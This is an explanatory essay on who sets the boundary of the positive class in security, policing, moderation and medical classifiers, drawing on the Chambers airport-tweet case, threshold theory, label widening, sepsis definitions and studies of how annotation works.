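# Who decides what counts as positive in safety-critical classifiers

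## What a positive class is and the points at which its boundary is set

A classifier is a procedure, usually a computer program, that sorts cases into classes. In security, policing and online moderation, it commonly has two classes, the cases that somebody wants to find and everything else. The cases somebody wants to find are the positive class, a term that doesn't imply approval. The *mlr Tutorial* (2016), a guide to a machine-learning package for the programming language R, describes the positive class as "the category of greater interest", and somebody has to choose that category. In the tutorial's breast cancer example, the software treats benign tumours as the positive class by default because "benign" comes first in the list of values, so a user who wants to find cancers must change the setting.

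Suppose an airport wants a filter for bomb threats that reads public posts mentioning the airport and passes the worrying ones to a security officer. A post announcing a planted bomb clearly belongs in the positive class. Such posts are the core category, the cases that nearly everyone agrees the system exists to find. But most posts containing the word "bomb" are of other kinds, such as a delayed passenger's joke about blowing the place up, a fan's quotation from a film, or a newspaper's report on last week's evacuation. These belong to adjacent categories, which resemble the core category or have some link to it, and which the airport could count as positive or negative. The class definition is the rule, written or implied, that decides which categories count as positive.

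The filter learns from old posts that people have marked positive or negative, and each mark is called a label. If those people count jokes as threats, the filter will learn to flag jokes, and better engineering will only make it flag them more reliably. The airport wants to detect danger, which is a construct, meaning an idea that people try to measure but cannot observe directly. The training data contain a stand-in for danger, called the target variable, which might be whether security staff reported a post to the police. Construct validity is the degree to which the target variable tracks the construct.

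Once trained, the filter scores each new post and sends those above a chosen threshold to the officer. Suppose that in one month it flags 50 posts, of which 40 are threats under the airport's definition, and misses another 40 threats. Its precision, the share of flagged posts that are positive, is 40 out of 50, or 80%. Its recall, the share of all positive posts that it flags, is 40 out of 80, or 50%. Calculating either figure requires first deciding which posts are threats.

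### A joke about Robin Hood Airport

The High Court of Justice's *Chambers v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2012) describes a real case close to the invented one. In January 2010 Paul Chambers, who was due to fly from Robin Hood Airport in Doncaster, heard that bad weather had closed it. He posted on Twitter, where he had about 600 followers, that the airport had "a week and a bit" to sort itself out or he would blow it "sky high". Five days later an off-duty security manager found the post while searching for mentions of the airport. The manager's superior had to grade any perceived threat as either credible, which sent it to the Ministry of Defence, or non-credible, which sent it to the airport police. He graded this one non-credible, partly because Chambers had used his own name, and passed it on as the procedure required. The airport police took no action but referred it to South Yorkshire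 Police, who arrested Chambers. Magistrates convicted him of sending a message "of a menacing character", the Crown Court upheld the conviction, and the High Court quashed it in July 2012.

The airport was running a classification system without any machine learning. It had classes, a rule and an official who applied the rule. The rule had no grade for a post that was not a threat. The grade decided who received the report, so a post that the responsible manager did not believe still led to an arrest. A watchlist is also a classification system. Officials add names to it under written criteria, and those criteria define a class whether or not anyone trains a model on the result.

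### Five points at which somebody sets the boundary

The boundary of a positive class usually depends on several decisions. People choose a construct, define it, choose data as a proxy for it, label examples and set a threshold. They may work for different organisations.

Whoever commissions the system, whether a legislature, an agency or a company's management, usually chooses the construct. The Chambers case depended largely on this choice. The security manager did not know whether the post was a joke, and reported it because even a joke could cause major disruption. A filter for disruption ought to flag jokes. Parliament, however, had prohibited *menacing* messages, and the High Court held that the offence was not directed at inconvenience. A message lacked menace if its likely readers would brush it aside as a silly joke. The post is therefore positive if the construct is disruption and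 negative if it is menace. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out that people roughly agree on which messages are spam, whereas an employer who wants software to find "good" employees has to invent the class. An employer who chooses punctuality may disadvantage immigrants if they tend to live further from work, even where they outperform their colleagues in other respects.

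Legislators and agencies write the definition in public systems, and product or policy teams write it in private ones. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021), which governs terrorist content online, defines a positive class in law. The class covers incitement, soliciting, instruction in making weapons and threats to commit a terrorist offence. It excludes material that people share for educational, journalistic, artistic or research purposes, which seems to cover the newspaper report in the invented case. The same clause requires an assessment of the material's "true purpose" but does not specify who makes it. In practice, hosting companies make that judgement, as do the national authorities that can order them to remove a post within one hour.

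Which authority decides what counts as terrorist content depends on the country. FRA's *Regulating online terrorist content* (2026), an interview study from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, lists police, intelligence services, prosecutors and media regulators, with courts involved in only a few member states. Most of the experts interviewed, including most who work for the authorities, wanted a clearer definition. Several objected that the underlying definitions come from criminal law, where a court has time to weigh intent. A minority of officials liked having room for national circumstances. A vague definition may narrow the class in practice, since some officials told FRA that the vagueness made them more cautious and that they ordered removal only in clear-cut cases. This is the officials' own account, however, and civil-society experts in the same study feared that vagueness would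 widen the class.

Data scientists generally choose the data that stand in for the construct, in negotiation with managers and clients. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists about how they make this choice. They mostly started from the data they had and adjusted the target until it was acceptable, whereas textbook measurement starts with the idea, then designs a test, then collects data. They wanted a target that was valid, but also simple, predictable, portable to other settings and modest in the data and effort it needed. If a model could not predict a candidate target well, they might swap it for another. A swap like this can look like a technical detail and still undo the choice of construct. All fifteen worked in education or healthcare, so the study is only indirect evidence about security systems. Passi and Barocas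 (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, saw much the same flexibility during six months with a corporate data science team, and found that the team rarely considered ethics explicitly when formulating the problem.

The most convenient data for the bomb-threat filter would be the airport's archive of reports to the police. Chambers's post would be a positive example in that archive, although the manager who reported it thought it was not credible. The Crown Court drew a similar inference when it treated the staff's report as a sign of alarm, but the High Court held that the staff had only been doing their duty.

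The people who label the examples may be contractors, volunteers or police officers. They normally follow an annotation guideline, which explains how to apply the class definition, but no guideline covers every post. If it tells them to mark threats but doesn't mention jokes, each labeller has to decide whether a joking threat counts. Some labellers don't know they are labelling, such as a police officer who filed a report in 2010 that someone later used to train a model.

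The threshold is usually in the hands of the operator, the force or security desk that uses the system from day to day. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, derive the best threshold from the costs of each kind of mistake. If correct decisions cost nothing, their rule amounts to flagging a case whenever

*p* ≥ *F* / (*F* + *M*)

where *p* is the probability that the case is positive given what the system can observe, *F* is the cost of a false alarm and *M* is the cost of a missed case. An airport that considers a missed threat 99 times as bad as a false alarm should flag any post with at least a 1% chance of being a threat. One that considers them equally bad should wait for 50%. The data do not supply these costs; somebody has to judge them. Moving the threshold leaves the definition untouched and changes only how much doubt the operator will accept, but the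 cases that a lower threshold lets in will often be adjacent ones, since those look most like the core.

British police have disagreed about where to set this threshold. They search about 19 million custody photographs on the Police National Database for faces that resemble a suspect's. According to Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the system wrongly matched women, Black people and people aged 40 and under more often than others. They raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. But the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, and the chiefs reversed the decision the next month after forces complained of losing investigative leads. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the independent tests reports that, at the setting police use, a search returns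 the true match more than 99% of the time if the database contains it. This figure is the system's recall, and it doesn't measure how many other people's photographs the search also returns. Wilding and Boffey report that at certain settings false matches were almost 100 times more frequent for Black women than for white women. Trained staff check every match before anyone acts on it, and by November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. Still, police chiefs themselves decided how to weigh leads against false matches. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* notes that the field has no legal standard and that forces differ in how they ensure performance.

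### Errors under the definition and errors in the definition

People who object to a classifier's decision may be complaining that it misapplied the definition of a positive or that the definition itself is wrong. Suppose the airport's guideline counts jokes as threats. The filter flags a comedian who posted that tonight's show at the airport hotel was going to bomb. This is an error even under the airport's definition, and more or better training data might prevent the next one like it. The filter also flags a passenger who joked about blowing up the runway. Anyone testing the filter against the airport's rule will record this decision as correct, so the passenger can only object to the definition. The airport's precision and recall don't address that objection, because both are calculated on the assumption that the definition is right.

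Hardt and Recht give the example of a company that has a perfect estimate of how many hours each applicant will work over the next five years and hires everyone above a cut-off. The company makes no errors under its definition of a productive employee, but it shuts out people who are likely to take the parental leave it offers its own staff.

Even for errors under the definition, accuracy figures are reliable only if the test labels are correct. Developers usually test a model on examples labelled by the same process as the training data. If that process was consistently wrong in some way, the model will reproduce the mistake and the test will count it as correct. Passi and Barocas write that there is then "simply no way to know when the model is making mistakes". Their example is using arrests as a proxy for crimes when police arrest some groups more readily than others.

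A definition can be wrong in what it measures or in the values behind it. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) point out in *Measurement and Fairness* that COMPAS, a risk score for defendants in American courts, is meant to capture the risk of reoffending, while its documentation defines recidivism as a new arrest within two years. A critic may argue that arrests are a poor measure of reoffending, and evidence about policing can affect that dispute. Another critic may accept the measure but object, as a matter of values, that a court should not detain people for what they might do. Jacobs and Wallach want disputes about values to be conducted openly as such, because the people a system affects have little access to mathematical arguments.

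The two complaints are hard to separate when the definition is vague. Chambers formally alleged an error under the definition. He did not challenge the statute, but argued that his post fell outside it. To agree with him, the judges first had to say what "menacing" meant, and that set part of the boundary.

### Kinds of adjacency

Adjacent cases border on the core category for different reasons, and five of these recur in real systems.

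| Kind of adjacency | In the bomb-threat filter | In other systems |
|---|---|---|
| Association with a core member | A friend of someone who sent a threat | An associate of a terrorism suspect |
| A proxy for the core event | A post that staff reported to the police | An arrest that stands in for a crime |
| A lower degree of the same thing | An angry post hoping that the airport burns down | A post that is offensive but not hateful |
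| The same topic with a different purpose | A news report about an evacuation | A student's question about how a virus spreads |
| A preference that implies a boundary | A post that officers would rather read first | An answer that raters liked less than another |

Preference judgments can set the boundary even if nobody involved thinks of them as classification. Suppose the airport, instead of defining a positive, shows its officers pairs of posts and asks which they would look at first. A model trained on their answers will give every post a score, including jokes. Once someone picks a cut-off score, it determines which jokes count as positive, though no one wrote a rule about jokes. Chatbot developers use the same method to build reward models, which score another model's answers during training.

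A single case can be adjacent in more than one way, and people who disagree about a case may have different ways in mind. Someone who reads Chambers's post as a feeble threat will see a question of degree and ask how serious a threat must be to count, while someone who reads it as a joke will see a question of purpose, which is hard to tell from the words alone. The High Court considered who was likely to read the post, that Chambers had sent it to nobody at the airport, and how little anyone had done about it for five days. A filter that receives only the text of a post has none of that information, however carefully its owners write the definition.

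## What labelling an adjacent category as positive does to a classifier

Most classifiers learn to estimate how often past cases with the same features were labelled positive. If labellers change which cases they label positive, the score measures something different.

Let *x* stand for everything the classifier can observe about a case, such as the words of a post. Let *a*(*x*) be the probability that a case with those features is core, and *b*(*x*) the probability that it is adjacent. Suppose labellers mark every core case as positive, along with a share *λ* (lambda) of the adjacent cases, picked at random, and nothing else. A case with features *x* then has a positive label with probability

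*a*(*x*) + *λb*(*x*)

Given enough examples and a flexible enough model, the trained score tends towards this sum. When *λ* is 0, the score is the probability that the case is core. When *λ* is 1, it is the probability that the case is either core or adjacent.

In the airport's filter, an unmistakable bomb threat scores 1 and an unmistakable joke scores *λ*, the share of jokes labelled as threats. If labellers marked 30% of jokes as threats, a threshold of 0.5 still flags the threat and lets the joke through. If they marked every joke as a threat, the labels no longer distinguish the two, so both posts score 1 and no threshold can separate them.

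### The limits of moving the threshold

Even a small *λ* can matter, because operators who fear misses set low thresholds. The airport that considers a missed threat 99 times as bad as a false alarm flags any post scoring at least 1%. If its labellers marked only 2% of jokes as threats, every unmistakable joke scores 2% and the filter flags them all. Raising the threshold above 2% would let the jokes through, along with any real threat scoring below the new threshold.

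Partial labelling can also put cases in the wrong order. Suppose labellers marked half of all jokes as threats. A post with a 60% chance of being a threat and a 40% chance of being a news report scores 0.6. A post with a 40% chance of being a threat and a 60% chance of being a joke scores 0.4 plus half of 0.6, or 0.7. An officer who reads the highest scores first will start with the post that is less likely to be a threat.

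Statistical methods can correct some kinds of faulty labelling. In *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Elkan and Noto (2008) wanted to find proteins that belonged in a specialised database, using an incomplete list of those proteins and a large unsorted set. They proved that if the list is a random share *c* of all the true positives, a classifier trained to tell listed from unlisted cases gives scores equal to *c* times the true probability. The scores therefore rank cases correctly, and dividing them by *c* recovers the probabilities. In an artificial example where *c* was 0.2, they estimated it at 0.193 from 20 labelled cases. The correction works because the incomplete list scales every positive by the same factor. A widened label scales adjacent cases by *λ* and leaves core cases unscaled, so dividing the score by a constant doesn't change their relative weights.

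Random mistakes are also easier to correct than a widened label. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) studies labels that flip by accident, at a rate that depends only on whether the case is truly positive or negative. If 20% of negatives are wrongly labelled positive, every score moves into the range from 0.2 to 1, and a case that is 50% likely to be positive now scores 0.6. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 restores the best possible classifier. On one artificial data set, the paper's methods reached over 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted. But when an airport counts jokes as threats, all the flipped labels fall on jokes. Scores for jokes rise by *λ* while scores for news reports don't change, so a single new threshold can't correct for both.

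The formula also assumes that labellers pick adjacent cases at random, which they probably don't. If they tend to mark the alarming jokes and skip the feeble ones, *λ* varies from post to post, and an alarming joke may score close to 1 even though labellers marked few jokes overall. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* (2025) treats such selective labelling as a particularly difficult case. Methods for handling it generally have to estimate each example's chance of being labelled or make restrictive assumptions about how labellers chose.

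### A worked example with a million people

Suppose an agency screens 1,000,000 people, of whom 1,000 are core cases and 20,000 are adjacent cases. It can train a narrow classifier, with only core cases labelled positive, or a broad one, with adjacent cases labelled positive too. The percentages in this table are assumptions, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Category | People | Flagged by the narrow classifier | Flagged by the broad classifier |
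|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 900 (90%) |
| Adjacent | 20,000 | 1,000 (5%) | 16,000 (80%) |
| Everyone else | 979,000 | 979 (0.1%) | 4,895 (0.5%) |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 2,879 | 21,795 |

Both classifiers find the same 900 core people, who make up 31% of the people the narrow classifier flags and 4.1% of those the broad one flags. An investigator will review about three files for each core person on the narrow list and about 24 on the broad list.

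The agency's own test would probably make the broad classifier look better than the narrow one, because the broad labels count the 16,000 adjacent people it flags as correct. Its measured precision would be 16,900 out of 21,795, or 77.5%, up from 31% for the narrow classifier, even though the share of flagged people who are in the core category fell from 31% to 4.1%. If the testers also judged the narrow classifier against the broad labels, they would measure a recall of only 9% (1,900 of 21,000 positives) and might well conclude that it was failing.

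You cannot calculate the 4.1% from the 77.5% alone. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2017) shows how to correct performance figures when some of the positive labels are wrong, but the correction needs the true proportions of the classes. An agency that labelled everyone "positive" would have to find out which of them were core.

Adjacent people also account for about half of the narrow classifier's false alarms, though they are only 2% of the population. Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, has seen something similar. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes how the company uses a language model to label a daily sample of posts and estimate how often users see prohibited material. If 0.1% of what users see breaks a rule, and the model wrongly labels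 0.1% of everything else as violations, about half of the violations it reports are false. Pinterest's specialists typically find that these false positives are borderline material. Pinterest still counts such posts as errors, because its written policy doesn't cover them, and uses them to tighten the model's instructions. A company could also remove these errors by widening its policy, which would improve its accuracy figures without changing the model.

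Since so many errors come from adjacent cases, a classifier's measured performance depends on how common those cases are. If the adjacent group in the example doubled to 40,000, with the total population unchanged, the same narrow classifier would flag 3,859 people and its precision would drop from 31% to 23%. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) has an example of the same effect with three classes. The target class stays the same size and the classifier still finds three quarters of it, but the mix of the other two classes changes, so the share of non-target cases that the classifier correctly does not flag falls from 87.5% to about 81%.

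### Evidence from sepsis

Doctors use several definitions of sepsis, a dangerous organ failure caused by infection, so hospital data can show how much the choice of definition affects a classifier's measured performance. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran one widely used prediction model on 198,494 hospital visits and scored the same predictions against three definitions. The broadest definition covered 2.9% of visits, and 11.4% of the model's alerts were correct at the cut-off that best balanced missed cases and false alarms. The figure was 5.9% under a definition covering 2.0% of visits and 6.8% under one covering 1.2%.

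Breadth can't be the whole explanation, since the middle definition had the lowest precision and the hospitals had trained the model on the broadest one. The study also complicates the claim that broad labels destroy the distinction between core and adjacent cases. The AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, was 0.89 under the broadest definition and 0.94 under the narrowest. Patients who met the narrowest definition were apparently easier to tell apart from everyone else, so they got high scores despite the broad training labels. Other classifiers trained on broad labels may rank core cases fairly high for the same reason. But most of the negatives in this comparison didn't have sepsis under any definition, so a high AUROC doesn't show that the model could separate patients who met the narrowest definition from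 those who met only the broadest.

Small changes in a definition can matter as much as the choice of model. *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance* (Cohen, Foster and colleagues, 2024) compares three kinds of model trained on intensive-care records under three readings of a single sepsis definition. The readings differed only in how they set the time of onset, yet the number of sepsis cases ranged from 867 to 2,178. Switching between readings changed the AUROC by up to 6 percentage points, while switching between models changed it by 1 to 5. The worst model under the most favourable reading scored better than the best model under the least favourable. Much of the difference between readings came from which patients each one excluded, and it narrowed when the researchers applied the same strict exclusions to all three.

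### People outside both categories

In the worked example, the broad classifier flags 4,895 people who are neither core nor adjacent, five times as many as the narrow one. The factor of five is an assumption, but some increase is likely, because a classifier relies only on features, and people outside the adjacent category share many features with people in it.

If 100 people have records that look identical to the classifier, and 1 is core, 59 are adjacent and 40 are neither, each scores 1% under narrow labels. Under broad labels each scores 60%, so a threshold of 50% flags all 100. Nobody labelled the 40 as positive and the agency's rule doesn't cover them, but they are flagged because they resemble the 59. In the airport's filter, the 40 would be people who post exaggerated complaints about delays in much the same words that others use to joke about bombs.

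*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compares hate-speech classifiers trained on human labels with ones trained on a language model's labels, using TikTok comments about immigration. The language model tended to over-flag comments about border control, and this carried over to the classifiers trained on its labels. Border control's share of their false alarms was four to five times its share of the test set, compared with 2.4 times for the classifier trained on human labels. These ratios are rough because the test set had only about 11 comments on the topic. With so few comments, leaving the topic out changed the overall score by at most 0.004, so a team watching only that score would not have noticed the problem.

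### Putting the cost of a miss in the threshold

Agencies often have a serious reason to label adjacent cases as positive, since missing a core case could be catastrophic. Lowering the classifier's threshold can account for that risk without changing the labels.

The rule from the previous section, *p* ≥ *F* / (*F* + *M*), comes from comparing the average loss from flagging a person with the average loss from leaving them alone. If the person has probability *p* of being core, flagging them is a mistake only if they are not core, so its average loss is (1 − *p*)*F*. Leaving them alone has an average loss of *pM*. Flagging does at least as well when (1 − *p*)*F* ≤ *pM*, which rearranges to the rule.

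A classifier with narrow labels can still flag many cases that are unlikely to be positive. If the agency in the worked example judges a miss to be 499 times as bad as a needless check, it should flag anyone with at least a 1 in 500 chance of being core. The average person's chance is 1 in 1,000, so the agency would check people who are only twice as likely as average to be core. Hardt and Recht give a more extreme example, where the target is one in a million, a false alarm counts as a loss of 100 and a find counts as a gain of 1,000,000. The best rule then flags any case with a probability of at least about 1 in 10,000.

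The narrow classifier would flag some adjacent people, but only because their features suggest they might be core. With a threshold of 0.2%, it flags an adjacent person whose features suggest a 0.5% chance of being core, but not one whose features suggest a 0.05% chance. The broad classifier is likely to flag both, because it gives adjacent people high scores for being adjacent.

Labelling every adjacent case as positive also treats missing one as just as bad as missing a core case. An agency might believe this, but using these labels applies that judgment whether or not anyone has considered it. If the agency thinks finding an adjacent person is worth a tenth as much as finding a core one, it can train separate scores for *a* and *b* and add a tenth of *b* to *a*. This is the formula for widened labels, with *λ* deliberately set to 0.1.

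Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, recommended training a classifier on the data as they stood and applying the costs of errors to the resulting probabilities. The usual alternative at the time was to change the balance of positive and negative examples, and Elkan proved how large the change should be. To make a standard 50% threshold behave like a 1% threshold, for example, a developer would give each negative example 1/99 of its normal weight. But Elkan argued that rebalancing had little effect on the standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods. scikit-learn, a Python machine-learning library, now includes a tool for tuning thresholds after training and cites Elkan's paper in its documentation.

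A threshold is also easier to inspect and reverse. It is a single number, and an auditor can ask what relative weight it implies for misses and false alarms. The British police chiefs who raised their facial-recognition threshold in 2024 lowered it again the next month. A developer who wants to reverse a broad label has to relabel the examples and retrain the model, and may find that nobody recorded which old positives were core.

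### When core cases are too rare to learn from

A threshold depends on the model's probabilities, which may not be useful if the model was trained on very few core cases. In the worked example, a classifier that flags nobody is 99.9% accurate. Elkan acknowledged that when all classes but one were rare, a popular decision-tree program often simplified its tree until it put every case in the common class, which made it "useless for decision-making" if missing a rare case had serious consequences. If a model gives every case the same score, no threshold can separate them. Elkan's remedy was to simplify the tree less and smooth its probability estimates, without changing the labels.

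Better software cannot fully make up for a shortage of positive examples, though. *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (Wang, 2020) proves that when positives are very rare, the precision of a standard probability model's estimates depends on the number of positives, however large the whole data set is. The typical error shrinks with the square root of that number, so halving it takes four times as many positives. Quadrupling the negatives barely changes it. Duplicating the positives doesn't help and can make the estimates worse. *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* (2021) extends the main result to more complex models.

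The best statistical argument for widening a class is that more positives make the estimate more precise. Adding the 20,000 adjacent people to the 1,000 core people gives 21 times as many positives, which would cut the typical error by a factor of about 4.6. But the smaller error applies to the estimate of *a* + *b*, the probability that a person is core *or* adjacent. If the agency wants to know *a*, the probability that a person is core, it has a precise estimate of a different quantity. The systematic review *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning* (2021) describes the same trade-off in medicine. A more inclusive definition gives the model more cases to learn from, but the added patients may be less severely ill and harder to distinguish from patients without sepsis.

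An agency can sometimes benefit from the extra examples without widening the class. *Predicting with Proxies* (Bastani, 2018) studies businesses and hospitals that have plenty of data on a proxy but little on the outcome they care about. The travel site Expedia, for example, has many records of customers clicking on hotels and far fewer of customers booking them. Clicks and bookings follow much the same pattern, except that people click on expensive hotels they won't book. Bastani's method trains a model on the clicks and then uses the bookings to correct it, mostly for the effect of price. Bastani proved that this can match the accuracy of simpler methods with exponentially fewer examples of the true outcome, relative to the number of features. One simpler method trains on both kinds of data at once and gives examples of the true outcome more weight, but this can reduce the error by only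 a constant factor. Pooling core and adjacent cases under a single label is a cruder version of that method, since it gives the core cases no extra weight.

In the worked example, the agency would train on all 21,000 people and then use the 1,000 core cases to correct the result. The method works well only if core and adjacent cases differ in few features. This is doubtful for threats and jokes, where the difference may depend on the tone of the whole post. The method also requires labels that distinguish core from adjacent cases, so a shortage of core examples is a reason to collect adjacent ones but not to merge the two. An agency with no confirmed core cases, perhaps because it fears a kind of attack that has never happened, cannot make the correction. It can still train a classifier on adjacent cases, but it will have no data to estimate how many of the people it flags are core.

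## How a written definition becomes labels

Hardly anyone chooses *λ*, the share of adjacent cases labelled positive, on purpose. It results from turning a written definition into a data set, and the definition can shift at several stages. Data scientists may change what the labels record before labelling starts. Labellers then have to interpret their instructions, and their standards can drift.

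### Fitting the target to the data

Guerdan and colleagues interviewed eight data scientists in education and seven in healthcare. One researcher wanted to predict complications of diabetes and began with a cardiovascular condition, but it was hard to predict, so the researcher switched to a measure of kidney function. The project's stated aim stayed the same, but a patient with heart disease and healthy kidneys would now count as negative instead of positive. The model's inputs also included kidney measurements closely related to the new target, so it was unclear how much the model was really predicting. The researcher accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, but would have been stricter about a model for use in a clinic.

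The interviewees were more flexible about validity than about predictive performance. One used an AUROC of 0.7 as the cut-off for continuing a project. No single number measures validity in the same way, and several tolerated a less valid target when it was simpler or cheaper.

Changing a definition after seeing the data can also improve it. Another interviewee needed to identify animals with particular diseases in veterinary records, which had no mature classification scheme like the one for human patients. Working with a vet, the interviewee looked for animals the current rule had misclassified, then amended the rule, for example by adding a condition about white blood cell counts. They repeated this 20 to 30 times, and the interviewee accepted that about 10% of cases would remain mislabelled. The vet checked each revision against an expert's understanding of the disease. The change in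 the diabetes project was based on the model's performance, which did not show whether the new target was closer to what the researcher had set out to measure.

### Guidelines that ask for opinions and guidelines that impose a rule

Once a team has chosen a target, it often needs people to label examples. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of annotation guideline. Under a descriptive guideline, labellers give their own views, so the data set works like a survey. Under a prescriptive guideline, they apply one view set out in the guideline, whether or not they share it. A researcher studying what people find hateful needs a descriptive guideline, and a company enforcing its content policy needs a prescriptive one. Röttger and colleagues argue that most data sets for language tasks had been built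 without deliberately following either approach, so they neither recorded a range of opinion nor applied one rule consistently.

To test how instructions affect labels, researchers gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 people. One group answered whether they personally felt each post was hateful. Another used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question as the second but received only a short definition.

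| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The 73.9% agreement in the first row is only modestly better than chance, because the kappa of 0.20 implies that people labelling at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 67% of the time. Pairs of labellers would have agreed about 73% of the time if 3 of the 20 had dissented on every post, and 90% of the time if one had.

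Labellers given the short definition agreed with each other no more than labellers asked for their opinions, and the same posts tended to divide both groups. Those given the definition seem to have relied on their own views. An agency that gives its labellers a one-sentence definition may therefore believe it has imposed a rule when it has only collected their opinions. The labels then depend on who the labellers are, and Röttger and colleagues cite evidence that non-Black labellers are more likely to rate African American English as toxic.

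High agreement doesn't make a guideline right, since twenty people can agree almost perfectly that jokes are threats if the guideline defines them that way. But a detailed guideline puts the boundary in writing, where other people can read it and object to it. It also makes disagreement informative, because when two labellers differ, either someone has misapplied the rule or the rule has a gap. Under a descriptive guideline, they may hold different opinions, and a majority vote discards the minority's.

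### Asking about the facts or about the rule

Even with a clear rule, the labels depend on whether labellers know they are enforcing it. A team might ask them only about facts and let a computer apply the rule, thinking this more objective. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether the labels would differ in *Judging facts, judging norms*, using four invented codes: a dress code, a policy on school meals, a building's rules about dogs and a forum's rules for comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. They collected 2,000 images or comments for each code, and 20 people labelled each item under each set of instructions.

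In the factual version, participants said whether each of the three features was present. They did not see the rule, and the researchers recorded a violation if a participant ticked any feature. In the rule version, participants read the code, said whether the item violated it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. Logically, the two methods should give the same result.

The factual version produced more violations in all four settings. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. Recording a violation for any one of three features gives each item three chances to fail, but this can't fully explain the gap, because participants in the factual version also reported 11 of the 12 individual features more often. A lack of context can't fully explain it either, because the gap remained when the researchers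 told the factual group what the judgments were about, such as whether clothes could be worn in an office or school. The gap was generally widest for contentious items. Among meals on which at least 20% of the factual group disagreed with the rest, 63% received significantly different judgments under the two methods.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that participants gave the benefit of the doubt when their answer amounted to an accusation. Wrongly finding a violation could harm the dog's owner, while wrongly describing the dog is only a mistake. The threshold rule *F* / (*F* + *M*) can express this. Suppose a labeller is 60% sure that a dog counts as large. If both kinds of mistake seem equally bad, the threshold is 50% and the labeller answers yes. If a wrongful accusation seems twice as bad as a missed violation, the threshold rises to 67% and the labeller answers no. The experiment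 did not test this explanation directly, but if it is right, labellers already apply their own threshold, and an operator who later raises the classifier's threshold to avoid false accusations may be adjusting for the same harm a second time.

Models trained on the factual labels predicted more violations because their training data contained more of them. When the researchers tested them against people's direct judgments of whether the rule was broken, they had more false positives in every setting than models trained on the rule labels. The loss of accuracy was comparable to the loss from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding at least half of the data. On the comments, switching to a larger model improved accuracy by about 2%, while training the small model on rule labels instead improved it by about 5.5%.

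These comparisons treat the direct judgment as the correct one, but somebody who thinks people are too lenient about school meals might prefer the factual labels. The participants were also online workers applying invented rules to strangers' meals, and professional moderators may behave differently. Still, the experiment shows that the two questions are not interchangeable. In the airport's filter, a labeller asked only whether a post mentions blowing up the airport would mark Paul Chambers's joke as positive, while one asked whether the post was menacing might well agree with the High Court that it was not.

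The two pairs of terms are easy to confuse. Both kinds of guideline in Röttger and colleagues' experiment are factual under Balagopalan and colleagues' scheme, because even annotators given the detailed version judged whether a post met the criteria for hate speech, not whether it broke a platform's rules.

### Standards that drift when clear cases become rare

Labellers' standards can also change while the guideline stays the same. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) asked 21 Harvard students to judge whether each of 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue ones rarer for some of the students. Those students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students who saw a constant share of blue dots did not change their judgments.

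The shift persisted in further experiments when the researchers warned participants that blue dots would become rarer, told them to be consistent, or paid them for consistency. When blue dots became more common, the category narrowed instead. The effect also appeared in more complex judgments. As threatening faces became rarer, participants judged more of the neutral faces to be threatening, and as unethical research proposals became rarer, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

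A classifier's owners could easily create these conditions. If the airport's filter works and blatant threats stop reaching the people who label new posts, those people may start to mark bitter jokes as threats. The next version of the filter will learn from those labels. The *λ* in the training data would then rise even though no one had changed the guideline.

Later experiments suggest that this depends on whether people find out if they were right. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) repeated the dot experiment online in a preregistered study, *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, reducing blue dots from 50% to 10% of the total. Without feedback, the 51 participants in the analysis widened the category of blue, as in the original study. When the program told them after each dot whether they had answered correctly, they narrowed it. A second experiment with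 rounded and bumpy shapes gave similar results, except that people who had just finished a round with feedback did not then widen the category.

Research on visual search also points towards narrowing. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 results from 29 publications on tasks such as looking for weapons in baggage scans. People became much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, particularly if they received feedback after each attempt. The average effect may be inflated, since smaller studies tended to report larger effects. Caruso and colleagues also review recent experiments on spotting road hazards and cancerous blood cells. In these, withholding feedback removed the reluctance but didn't reliably produce the widening that Levari and colleagues had found.

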